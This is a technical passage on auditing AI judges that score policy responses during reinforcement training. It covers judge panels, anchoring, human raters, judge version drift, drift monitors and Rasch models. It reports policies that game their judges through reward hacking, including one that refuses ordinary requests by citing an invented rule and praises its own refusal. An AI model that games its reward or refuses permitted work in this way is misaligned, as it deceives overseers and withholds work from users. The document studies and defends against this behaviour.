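$$\text{FPR}_{\text{panel}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \;\ge\; \prod_i \text{FPR}_i$$

A panel that requires a unanimous vote accepts at least as many wrong answers as independent judges would. Switching to a majority vote doesn't fix this, because a majority vote accepts every answer that a unanimous vote accepts, and more.

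In Zhou's data, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers. It would have accepted 47% even if the judges' errors had been independent, so overlap among their errors explains only eight of the 55 percentage points. The bigger problem was that training against one judge had raised the false-positive rates of all three, and two of them now each accepted more than 90% of wrong answers.

A panel can still be useful on responses that no policy has optimised. Zhou also had three judges assess programs from a model that had not trained against any of them. The strict panel passed 16% of the wrong programs, and the best single judge passed 26%. But when the panel supplied the reward in the mathematics experiment, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge that played no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%. Mahmoud and colleagues use their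 panel only for evaluation.

The evaluator can also overlap with the training judges by accident. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers and was also one of the models that supplied the training reward. The paper's comparison of medical scores is therefore not a fully independent test of its training methods. In that comparison, training on a simple average of two judges gave a final score of 0.307, which was worse than the 0.339 from training on the best single judge.

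### When a stronger judge is fooled too

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether a stronger judge would detect what a training judge missed. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is an open 120-billion-parameter reasoning model. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to predict those scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first and were also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for policies built on three different models.

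With the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the top score from their training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. In these cases, the gold judge worked as an independent measure should. With the reasoning judges, the policies' scores from the gold judge kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it was refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule that forbade them, and adding a note that praised the refusal.

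Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this trick didn't help. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from a baseline model. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar tricks to score 86.2% on the hard prompts.

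The gold judge may have failed partly because the training judges learned by copying its reasoning. They could have picked up its weaknesses, and a policy that exploited those weaknesses would then fool both. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores alone. Policies trained with these judges did badly under the gold judge, as did policies trained with non-reasoning judges. On ordinary responses, the two kinds of 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge performed almost equally well. Their agreement with the gold judge was 85.9 with the copied reasoning and 85.1 without it, on a scale where 100 is perfect. An auditor should therefore avoid any model that helped to train the judge. That isn't sufficient, though, because GPT-4.1 also rewarded the trick despite having no part in training the judges.

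Another AI judge can score any kind of task and mainly requires computing power. In these experiments, the reasoning judge used 32 processors, as many as the policy's training, because it had to grade every response in the run. An audit grades only a small fraction of that many responses.

### A judge that answers first

When Zhou told the same small judge to solve each problem independently before scoring, its false-positive rate was still 0.719 on 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched, and the rate dropped to 0.012. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. With so few problems, 0.012 is only about one wrong answer accepted, but the rate was just as low on the full test set when the judge solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers.

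Zhou's explanation is *anchoring*: a judge that sees an answer before it has one of its own tends to drift towards it. If the judge's answer really is independent, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy on those problems}$$

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so a judge that compared the policy's answers with its own would accept at most 7% of the wrong ones. The judge that Zhou had only told to solve the problem accepted ten times that share, so it can't have been comparing the policy's answer with an independent one. An auditor can apply the same check to any judge that is supposed to work independently, but has to measure the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, since these may be harder than average for the judge as well.

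Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the judge that solved the problems without seeing the answers could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on.

The method depends on the judge's ability to do the task. Zhou sampled 16 programs for each of a set of programming problems and let a judge choose the best. With an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge, the pass rate of the chosen programs was 0.38 higher than their true success rate on hidden tests. Making the judge commit to a solution first cut the gap to 0.23. The same change raised the gap for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

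A different error occurs if the policy learns to solve problems that the judge can't. The judge will reject the policy's new correct answers, and real progress will look like exploitation. This could easily happen, since the policy in Kenton and colleagues' runs overtook its judge.

A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers shares an error with the policy only when both reach the same wrong answer, which is probably more common between models of the same family. This method also requires answers that can be matched, which rules out essays and most medical advice. In an audit, solving the problem without seeing the response takes less compute, because the judge can use one solution per prompt for every checkpoint. If the judge sees the response, it has to solve the problem again for each one.

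### Human raters

For open-ended work, expert ratings are often the only measure that doesn't depend on a language model. Expert raters can also notice a trick that nobody has thought to look for. Liu and colleagues found the invented rules by reading responses that two strong AI judges had scored highly.

Human ratings can also share the judge's errors. Zhou cites research from 2023 in which both people and the reward models trained to imitate them preferred convincingly written answers to correct ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them. Zhou's experiments used an AI judge instead of human evaluators and had a similar outcome.

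Humans are therefore a weak measure when they judge how an answer reads instead of checking it. A rater who skims the picture-counting solution from Wang's policy may well pass it, though they would reject it if they added up the numbers. Raters need references, a calculator, the answer key if there is one, and enough time to check. If the training judge learned from human preferences, it may also have learned the raters' weaknesses, and a policy that exploits them will look good to similar raters.

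If two experts each spend ten minutes scoring every one of the 600 responses in the invented run, the work takes 200 hours. Expert time is expensive, so most audits will have to give the experts a random sample and use cheaper measures for the rest.

### Which scores to collect

Whichever measures the auditor chooses, every checkpoint should answer the same prompts. In the invented run, the improvement of 0.10 had a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.18 when the two sets of responses were treated as separate samples. Suppose the auditor instead matches the responses by prompt and finds that 45 prompts went from fail to pass and 15 from pass to fail. The improvement is still 0.10, but the interval narrows to 0.05 to 0.15, because differences in difficulty between prompts no longer add noise.

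Every rater should also score every response, which testers call a *crossed design*. Suppose one doctor would pass 60% of a set of responses and a stricter colleague only 50%. If the stricter doctor scores step 0 and the other scores step 400, the pass rate will rise by 0.10 with no change in quality, as much as the whole improvement in the example. If both score both checkpoints, their difference in strictness cancels out. When experts can score only a sample, the auditor should draw prompts at random and give each expert the responses from all checkpoints to those prompts. A many-facet Rasch model works with some scores missing, provided that the raters' work overlaps.

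Raters shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote a response, because they may expect the later one to be better. The auditor should remove the labels and shuffle the order for human raters, and show an AI judge each response in a fresh conversation with no step number in the prompt. Raters may still identify late responses if these are recognisably longer or have a distinct style.

*Two Watches* shows how to test for this kind of bias. Reardon and colleagues looked for state tests that had changed without notice by searching the records wherever a state's trend was far from NAEP's. To guard against finding changes just because they expected them, they mixed in cases where the trends nearly agreed and searched without knowing which was which. They found changes only in the cases where the trends were far apart. An auditor can do something similar by giving a rater two batches of step-0 responses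 as if they came from different checkpoints. A rater who scores one batch clearly higher is responding to something other than training.

The record for each score should include the prompt, the training step, the rater, the exact version of any AI judge, and a separate verdict on each rubric criterion. An auditor who has only the total can't work out later which criterion a gain came from.

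## Checking whether the judge itself has changed

The judge's exact version belongs in the record because the judge can change during a training run. Developers may edit its prompt or settings. If another company hosts the judge, that company may replace the model without changing its name.

After a run ends, an auditor can keep this problem out of comparisons between checkpoints by re-scoring all the saved responses with one version of the judge. This doesn't repair the run, because the policy has already trained on the original scores. It also doesn't help anyone interpret the score chart during training. For that, the auditor needs a *fixed re-scoring set*, an unchanging collection of responses that the judge re-scores at intervals.

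In the invented run, the 300 responses from step 0 can serve as the set. The judge passed 150 of them at the start. If it passes about 150 again at step 400, a change in the judge probably doesn't explain the 0.30 rise. If it passes 180, its pass rate on the same responses has risen by 0.10. If the judge has become equally lenient towards the step 400 responses, that change accounts for a third of the rise.

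### Trend scoring

Testing organisations call this check *trend scoring*. NAEP gives its current scorers responses that earlier scorers marked, and compares the new scores with the old ones. But the choice of old responses can make the scoring appear to have changed when it hasn't.

Suppose the auditor wants to go on checking the judge after step 400, using the 300 responses from that checkpoint. The judge passed 240 of them, or 80%. Suppose also that it is somewhat inconsistent, so that on a second scoring it passes 90% of the responses it passed the first time and 40% of those it failed. (These percentages are from an example in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* by McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023.) If the auditor has it re-score all 300 responses, it will pass 216 of the earlier passes and 24 of the earlier failures. The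 total is 240 again, as it should be.

However, only 60 of the 300 responses failed, and failures are the most useful responses for detecting new leniency. The auditor therefore picks 50 passes and 50 failures. An unchanged judge would then be expected to produce this table:

| First verdict | Pass on re-scoring | Fail on re-scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Fail | 20 | 30 | 50 |
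| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The pass rate rose from 50% to 65% even though the judge had not changed. Some of the failures were borderline responses that failed by bad luck the first time, and a sample with extra failures contains more of these. With 90 passes and 10 failures, the pass rate would have dropped from 90% to 85%. Measures of agreement also depend on the mix of passes and failures in the sample. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is one of the statistics that NCES, the agency behind NAEP, calculates for re-scored responses. In the example from McClellan and colleagues, kappa is 0.50 when the sample matches the original mix and 0.41 when the sample has 90% passes.

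Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of scoring conditions for the testing company ETS in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (2025). The usual paired t-test raised far too many false alarms when the rescored sample had equal numbers from each score category, but did not have this problem when the sample was proportional to the original scores. A proportional sample may contain very few responses in a rare category, which is partly why NAEP mixes the two sampling methods.

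Their remedy is to compare like with like. On the first occasion, a second rater also scores some of the responses. For each first score $k$, let $\bar{x}_k$ be the average second score on that occasion, and let $\bar{y}_k$ be the average score that responses with the same first score get on the later occasion. The overall shift is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_k w_k\,(\bar{y}_k - \bar{x}_k)$$

where $w_k$ is how common the score $k$ originally was. Dividing the shift by its standard error gives a test. In the example, the pass rates of 90% and 40% are the same on both occasions, so the shift is zero whatever sample the auditor picks. If the later rates were 95% and 55%, the shift would be $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.07$. The judge would now pass 87% of the step-400 responses instead of 80%. In the simulations, tests of this type had average false-alarm rates of about 1% to 2% under all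 three ways of sampling.

An AI judge allows a simpler version because it can score the same response repeatedly. The auditor can pick the set of responses using one round of scores, discard that round, and compare two fresh rounds, one from each occasion. Chance variation in the discarded scores then doesn't affect the comparison.

### What a new version does to scores

Sunkavalli had 12 judges from four providers score essays from a pool of 2,377, with each essay scored three times. The pool included 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On these essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below, but all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Taking the same number of points off every essay leaves a correlation unchanged,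 so a judge's correlation with human scores doesn't show how severe it is. On the English essays, the judges' average scores differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

Five pairs of judges each consisted of an older and a newer model from the same provider. In all five pairs, severity shifted between the two models by more than chance would explain. The agreement figures use a form of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily.

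| Change of version | Shift in average score (points of 1,000) | Change in agreement with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

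Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same, but this was wrong in at least four of the five cases. Agreement rose when the new version's average was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away. Llama, the exception, went from 30 points too lenient to 40 points too strict. This 71-point shift left it about as far from the human average as before, and its agreement hardly changed. An auditor who tracks only agreement could miss a change like that.

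Re-scoring the same essays with both versions works better. In tests on the collected scores, a paired comparison of just 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays because the change varied from essay to essay. Its standard deviation was between 47 and 104 points, depending on the pair, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of roughly 10 to 23 points. In the trend-scoring example, an unchanged judge reverses 16% of its verdicts. Re-scoring 300 responses would then measure a change in the pass rate with a standard error of about 0.023, and could detect shifts of about 0.05 or more.

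The comparison needs no human scores, because the judge's own earlier scores are the baseline. Human scores are useful for correcting the new version. Sunkavalli estimated that calibrating each Sonnet version on 100 human-scored essays would remove the false 133-point decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points in any one case. The correction may not carry over to other tasks, since the judges' severity differed between the Portuguese and English essays.

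It also helps to store the scores early, because the old judge can't score anything new once it has been withdrawn. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account halfway through the study. This showed up at the next round, when all 12 requests to score the study's fixed set of check essays failed.

The average change in a judge's scores can hide how its judging has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models as reviewers of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mostly in being more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 towards weak proposals and more lenient towards strong ones, so the average shift in its scores described neither change. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each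 proposal and could list defects, but its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad.

If a change in the judge shifts every score by the same amount, the shift cancels out within each GRPO group, so it doesn't affect training even though the score chart jumps. If the judge ranks the responses differently, training starts to reinforce different ones. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

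Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 scoring calls on a small fixed set of responses to find out which kind of change has occurred. If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates sound responses from flawed ones, developers should not use the new version. If the two versions' rankings differ more from each other than either version's rankings differ between repeated runs, developers should re-score everything or keep the old version. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, and more than 10% of responses cross the pass mark, they can recalibrate. Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the rule gave a sensible diagnosis for two later pairs of hosted models.

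A small fixed set of responses can give too high or too low an estimate of a shift. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the fixed set and 0.11 on the wider pool. The shift between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.45 on the fixed set and 0.73 on the pool. Drawing the set at random from the policy's own responses should reduce this error.

Switching to a newer judge in the middle of a run breaks the score record and may not bring the greater accuracy that developers expect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases of two model families. After correction for the number of tests, only two comparisons showed a reliable gain, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance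 Assessments* (2026) likewise found no consistent evidence that newer versions are better at judging relevance.

### A monitor for unannounced changes

A single paired test is enough when the auditor knows the date of a change. If the judge could change at any time, the auditor has to keep testing, and each test could raise a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, 27 independent tests have a 75% chance of raising at least one. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li examined the common practice of rerunning a z-test on a rolling window of recent scores whenever a new score arrives. This method raised an alarm on 75% of simulated streams in which the judge never changed.

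Li's alternative allows the auditor to look after every score without increasing the overall false-alarm rate. It begins with a fixed set of responses, 200 in the main experiments, that people have scored from 0 to 1 on each of $R$ criteria. At regular intervals the monitor draws one of them at random and gives it to the current judge. If the human score is $h$ and the judge's new score is $y$, the *rescaled gap* is

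$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

The gap is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree, and higher when the judge gives the higher score. The baseline, $g_0$, is the average gap over the whole set before monitoring begins.

The monitor then bets that the gap has moved. It starts with one unit of imaginary money, and after $n$ re-scored responses it has

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - g_0)\big)$$

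The stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier gaps, and a cap keeps the money from going below zero. This version makes money if the judge has become more lenient, and a second version, with the sign of $(g_i - g_0)$ reversed, does so if the judge has become stricter.

While the judge stays the same, the gap averages $g_0$ and each bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with one unit and never goes into debt has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever reaching $c$ units, however long the game lasts. The monitor runs $2R$ games, one for each criterion and direction. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, it raises an alarm when any game reaches

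$$c = \frac{2R}{\alpha}$$

**A worked example.** Take five criteria and a 5% error rate, so the threshold is $2 \times 5 / 0.05 = 200$. Suppose the judge becomes more lenient by 0.10 on one criterion. The formula halves differences in score, so the rescaled gap rises by 0.05. Without noise and with a constant stake of 1, the money grows by 5% with each re-scored response. It passes 200 when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 200}{\ln 1.05} \approx 108.6$$

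which means after 109 responses. A shift half as large would take 215. If the baseline is 0.5, the cap allows a stake of up to 2, which would cut the 109 to 56. Noise usually slows the growth, since a loss and a gain of the same percentage leave the gambler slightly poorer.

Li designed the monitor for a product in use, where a second monitor watches the scores of new responses for a decline. A stricter judge also lowers those scores, and the second monitor may react first. The rule therefore allows a waiting period of a set number of items after the second monitor's alarm. If the fixed set raises an alarm before the waiting period ends, the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise, the verdict is that the product changed. When both have changed, the verdict is that the judge changed, because scores from a changed judge are poor evidence about the product.

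Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items, with the judge changing after item 300 and one response re-scored for every five items. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, average scores rose by at most 0.072 on any criterion. The monitor detected the change in all 60 simulated streams, typically after 498 more items, or about 100 re-scored responses. All 60 streams contained the same version change, so the result does not show how reliably the monitor would detect others. On a second data set, of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 streams. With only 50 responses in the fixed set and one re-scoring per 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 streams on each data set. It raised 2 false alarms across 60 streams in which the judge did not change.

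A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test of the blame rule, because it also set off the second monitor. With a waiting period of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams, and in every stream of summaries. But in another experiment, where the judge re-scored the fixed set too rarely, the rule attributed 48 of 60 changes to the product when only the judge had changed.

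The false-alarm guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. Li's unchanged judge used stored scores, so it gave each response the same score every time. Most judges' scores vary even at the most deterministic setting, where only one of the 11 judges Sunkavalli tested was fully consistent. An auditor should average several scorings of each response when calculating $g_0$. Otherwise, chance errors in the baseline will look like a small, permanent shift, which may set off the alarm in a long enough run.

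The monitor needs few extra verdicts during training. Re-scoring one fixed response for every 20 training verdicts would add 5%, or 3,840 verdicts in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, which used 76,800. At 256 verdicts per step, re-scoring the 109 responses in the worked example would take about nine steps. The second monitor would need to detect rises instead of declines, and its alarm would mean less than in Li's setting because the policy's responses are supposed to change during training. If the fixed set triggers no alarm while the policy's scores rise, the policy may be improving or exploiting the judge.

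### Why a frozen judge passes

Li proves that changes in the product can't affect the fixed set, because its responses and human scores never change, so a shift in the judge's results on the set can be attributed to the judge with confidence. Exploitation can't affect the set either, because its responses come from step 0 and contain nothing the policy has learned to write since. A frozen judge will therefore pass every test described so far, even while it accepts more and more wrong answers from the current policy.

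The judge's mistakes matter when they fall on the responses the policy is writing now, and accuracy on the fixed set doesn't measure those mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that two judges with the same average error can push a policy in different directions if their mistakes fall on different responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* compared the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses that the policy wrote in a run. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below true accuracy for all 100 steps, which re-scoring old responses could not have established.

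Adding recent responses to the set lets the auditor detect later changes in how the judge treats the policy's current style, which a set from step 0 may miss. If the new responses also have scores from an independent measure, the auditor can see how much the judge overrates them. In the invented run, the judge and the independent measure both passed 50% of the step-0 responses, so the average rescaled gap was 0.50. On the step-400 responses, the judge passed 80% and the independent measure 60%, so the gap was $(0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.60$.

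That difference in gaps is the evidence of exploitation, and refreshing the response set carelessly can hide it or make it look like a change in the judge. If the auditor gives the new responses their own baseline, the monitor will treat 0.60 as normal and raise no alert. If the auditor mixes them into the old set and keeps the baseline of 0.50, the monitor will eventually report a change in the judge, although the judge is frozen. The auditor should therefore keep the original responses, add new ones in dated batches with separate baselines, and compare those baselines with each other.

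Each batch needs new labels, which take more expert time for open-ended work. A new batch also has no earlier scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the judge changed before the batch was added unless the old version of the judge is still available to score it.

Developers may also want to retrain the judge on the newly labelled responses. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining a reward model on verified outputs from the policy made it better at picking the policy's best image captions but less accurate on a standard benchmark. Retraining also produces a new judge, so the auditor has to measure every baseline again. The responses used for retraining can no longer test the judge fairly, so each new batch should include some that the judge never trains on.

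## Separating judge leniency from response quality with a many-facet Rasch model

The evidence of exploitation in the invented run is that the judge's pass rate rose from 50% at step 0 to 80% at step 400, while the independent measure's rose from 50% to 60%. Subtracting pass rates is enough when two raters each give every response a single verdict. A real audit may have three experts who each score part of the sample, several AI judges and a rubric of ten criteria. Testers use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, to put such verdicts on one scale.

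### The model

Suppose rater $j$ scores response $n$ on criterion $i$, and let $P_k$ be the probability that the score is $k$. The model is

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion.
- $\alpha_j$ is the severity of the rater.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for score $k$, the extra difficulty of getting $k$ instead of $k-1$.

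A pass-or-fail verdict has only one threshold, which can be absorbed into the difficulty. If $P$ is the chance of a pass, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j$$

The left side is the log-odds of a pass, measured in *logits*. If a response has a quality of 1.5, the criterion a difficulty of 1.0 and the rater a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are zero and the chance of a pass is 50%. A rater one logit more lenient would pass the response 73% of the time, an increase of 23 percentage points. If the stricter rater already passes a response 95% of the time, the lenient one passes it 98% of the time, an increase of only three points. The model uses log-odds because the same difference in leniency can change the chance of a pass by different amounts.

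The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language testers, applies the model to a German exam in which 18 trained raters scored essays by 307 candidates. The raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the spread among the candidates. For work of equal quality, the strictest rater's scores were 1.23 levels below the most lenient rater's on a four-level scale. The two strictest raters gave the same level to 60% of the 20 essays they both scored, the second-best agreement among 14 pairs. They agreed because both were harsh, and two judges that had become equally lenient would agree in the same way.

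### A term for each judge and checkpoint

The basic model gives each rater a single severity for the whole audit. To let a judge treat early and late responses differently, the auditor adds a term for each combination of judge $j$ and checkpoint $t$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j + \lambda_{jt}$$

Here the *interaction* term $\lambda_{jt}$ is judge $j$'s extra leniency towards responses from checkpoint $t$. (Testers usually subtract this term and call it extra severity.) Using it across the checkpoints of a training run is a proposal, not established practice, but testers already use very similar models.

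A related effect is *differential rater functioning over time*, in which a rater's standards change during scoring. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) describes several patterns, including raters who begin or end unusually strict and raters whose scores gradually move toward the middle of the scale. In simulated data, the paper's Rasch procedures were useful for finding these raters when the effects were at least moderate, but they detected more than half of the raters affected by practice or fatigue only when those effects were very large. In real exam scoring, Myford and Wolfe also found raters whose use of the score categories changed over time.

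With many checkpoints and few expert scores at each, separate estimates of $\lambda_{jt}$ will be noisy. A Bayesian version of the model reduces the noise by assuming that a rater's severity usually changes little from one occasion to the next:

$$\alpha_{jt} \sim \text{Normal}(\alpha_{j,t-1},\ \sigma_j)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma_j$ then measures how much rater $j$ drifts. The assumption suits gradual change. If a policy learns an exploit and the judge's false-positive rate jumps within 20 steps, the assumption may smooth the jump into a slope and obscure when it happened.

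In these models $t$ is the time of scoring, but in the checkpoint version it is the training step at which the policy wrote the response. The judge may score every checkpoint on the same day, so checkpoints are more like groups of candidates than days of marking. $\lambda_{jt}$ can be positive even when the judge is frozen, because the mix of responses changes between checkpoints.

Testers have a model for that case too. In the German exam, the guide's analysis added a term for each combination of rater and gender to check whether any rater favoured men or women, and found that none did. But women's essays scored 0.66 logits higher than men's overall, and a bias shared by all the raters could have produced that gap. The guide accepts the gap as real because a review of 165 earlier studies had found that women did slightly better on verbal tasks, and it warns that nobody can interpret a gap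 between groups without such prior knowledge. An auditor has no comparable knowledge of how much 400 steps of training should improve a policy, and so has to get it from the independent measure.

### The invented run in log-odds

The judge's log-odds of a pass rise from 0 to $\ln(240/60) = 1.386$, and the independent measure's from 0 to $\ln(180/120) = 0.405$. The interaction is the difference:

$$1.386 - 0.405 = 0.981$$

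As an odds ratio, this is $e^{0.981} = 2.67$. Between the two checkpoints, the odds of a pass grew by a factor 2.67 times as large under the judge as under the independent measure.

If all the verdicts were independent, the standard error would depend only on the passes and failures in the four cells:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{150}+\tfrac{1}{150}+\tfrac{1}{150}+\tfrac{1}{150}+\tfrac{1}{240}+\tfrac{1}{60}+\tfrac{1}{180}+\tfrac{1}{120}} \approx 0.25$$

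The 95% interval for the interaction would then run from about 0.50 to 1.47.

But the verdicts aren't independent, because both raters scored the same 600 responses to only 300 prompts. Both tend to pass the good responses, so some of the sampling error cancels when the auditor subtracts one rater's results from the other's. If the two raters agree on 120 passes at step 0 and 168 at step 400, allowing for this overlap reduces the standard error to about 0.18.

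Repeated verdicts on the same response make the formula understate the standard error. If both raters check five criteria on each response, every cell contains 1,500 verdicts, and the formula gives a standard error of about 0.11. But the five verdicts on a response tend to be correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the 1,500 verdicts carry about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the standard error is about 0.19.

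Resampling whole prompts handles both problems. The auditor draws 300 prompts at random with replacement, keeps every verdict attached to each one, and recalculates the interaction. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

The auditor can also compare the raters response by response. When exactly one of two raters passes a response, the model implies that the odds that the judge passed it depend only on the difference in leniency between the raters, because the response's quality cancels out. With the overlap assumed above, the judge alone passed 72 of the step-400 responses and the independent measure alone passed 12, a ratio of 6. At step 0, each passed 30 that the other failed, a ratio of 1. The interaction for an individual response is therefore $\ln 6 = 1.79$, with a standard error of about 0.40.

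This is larger than 0.981 because each checkpoint mixes strong responses with very weak ones, on which extra leniency hardly changes the verdict. Software that estimates each response's quality will give the larger kind of figure, so auditors should not compare it with an interaction calculated from pass rates.

### What anchoring changes

The four pass rates determine the interaction but not the gain in quality. Let $g$ be the gain in quality, and let $\lambda_J$ and $\lambda_I$ be the changes in leniency of the judge and the independent measure. Then

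$$g + \lambda_J = 1.386, \qquad g + \lambda_I = 0.405$$

There are three unknowns and only two equations, so every value of $g$ fits the data perfectly, and software needs an extra rule to choose one. The difference $\lambda_J - \lambda_I$ is 0.981 whatever the value of $g$.

A common rule requires the changes in leniency to add up to zero. The gain in quality is then 0.90, the average of the two raters' gains. The judge appears to have become 0.49 logits more lenient and the independent measure 0.49 logits stricter, but nothing in the data supports this split. The guide's procedure, which estimates everything else first and then adds the interaction, has the same problem and gives a gain of 0.86.

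*Anchoring* means fixing some values in advance. If the auditor trusts the independent measure to be equally strict towards both checkpoints, they fix $\lambda_I$ at zero. The gain in quality is then 0.405, and the remaining 0.981 is the judge's extra leniency.

The result can be no more reliable than the anchor. The table shows how the result changes if the second rater is also partly or wholly fooled by the late responses.

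| Second rater's pass rate at step 400 | Interaction | Quality gain, unanchored | Quality gain, anchored to second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.981 | 0.90 | 0.405 |
| 70% | 0.539 | 1.12 | 0.847 |
| 80% | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

In the bottom row, both raters are fooled equally, so the interaction is zero, the model fits perfectly, and it attributes the whole 1.386 to quality. An interaction near zero shows that the two raters' scores changed in the same way over training, but both raters may have been wrong.

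Zhou's experiment with a hidden answer key shows how much the choice of anchor can matter with real judges. In the run that several judges re-scored, the pass rate rose by 1.50 logits under the training judge and by 1.14 under Gemma. Anchoring the model to Gemma would attribute 1.14 logits of the training judge's increase to better answers and 0.36 to leniency. If the model were anchored to the answer key instead, the estimates would be a quality change of −0.06 logits and 1.56 logits of leniency.

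Adding more AI judges can make an unanchored model worse. Suppose nine AI judges are all fooled as badly as the training judge, and the independent measure is the tenth rater. The average gain across the ten raters is 1.29 logits. Each AI judge appears to have become only 0.10 logits more lenient, while the independent measure appears to have become 0.88 logits stricter. An auditor who discarded the rater with the largest apparent shift would discard the independent measure, which is the only accurate rater.

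### Linking the raters and checking the fit

The data must be *connected*, meaning that a chain of shared responses links every rater to every other. In the German exam, two raters scored each essay, and an 18th rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Those 34 essays were enough to put all 18 raters on one scale.

In an audit, the training judge scores every response and so connects all the data, but it is a poor link between checkpoints. Suppose one expert scores only step 0 and passes 50%, while another scores only step 400 and passes 60%. If the auditor leaves out the judge-by-checkpoint term, the model compares the experts through the judge. It then attributes the judge's whole gain of 1.386 logits to quality and estimates that the second expert is 0.981 logits stricter than the first. This mistakes the judge's leniency toward step 400 for severity in the second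 expert, and the fit doesn't reveal the error because the model reproduces all four pass rates exactly. To prevent this, at least one trusted rater has to score responses from both checkpoints.

According to the guide, estimates are usefully stable with at least 30 observations for each rater, criterion or other element, and at least ten for each score category. Estimating the interaction to within a few tenths of a logit takes far more observations, such as the 300 responses per checkpoint in the example.

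Fit statistics show whether a rater's verdicts follow the pattern that the model predicts. If a verdict $x$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the model gives a pass probability of $P$, the squared standardised residual is

$$z^2 = \frac{(x-P)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

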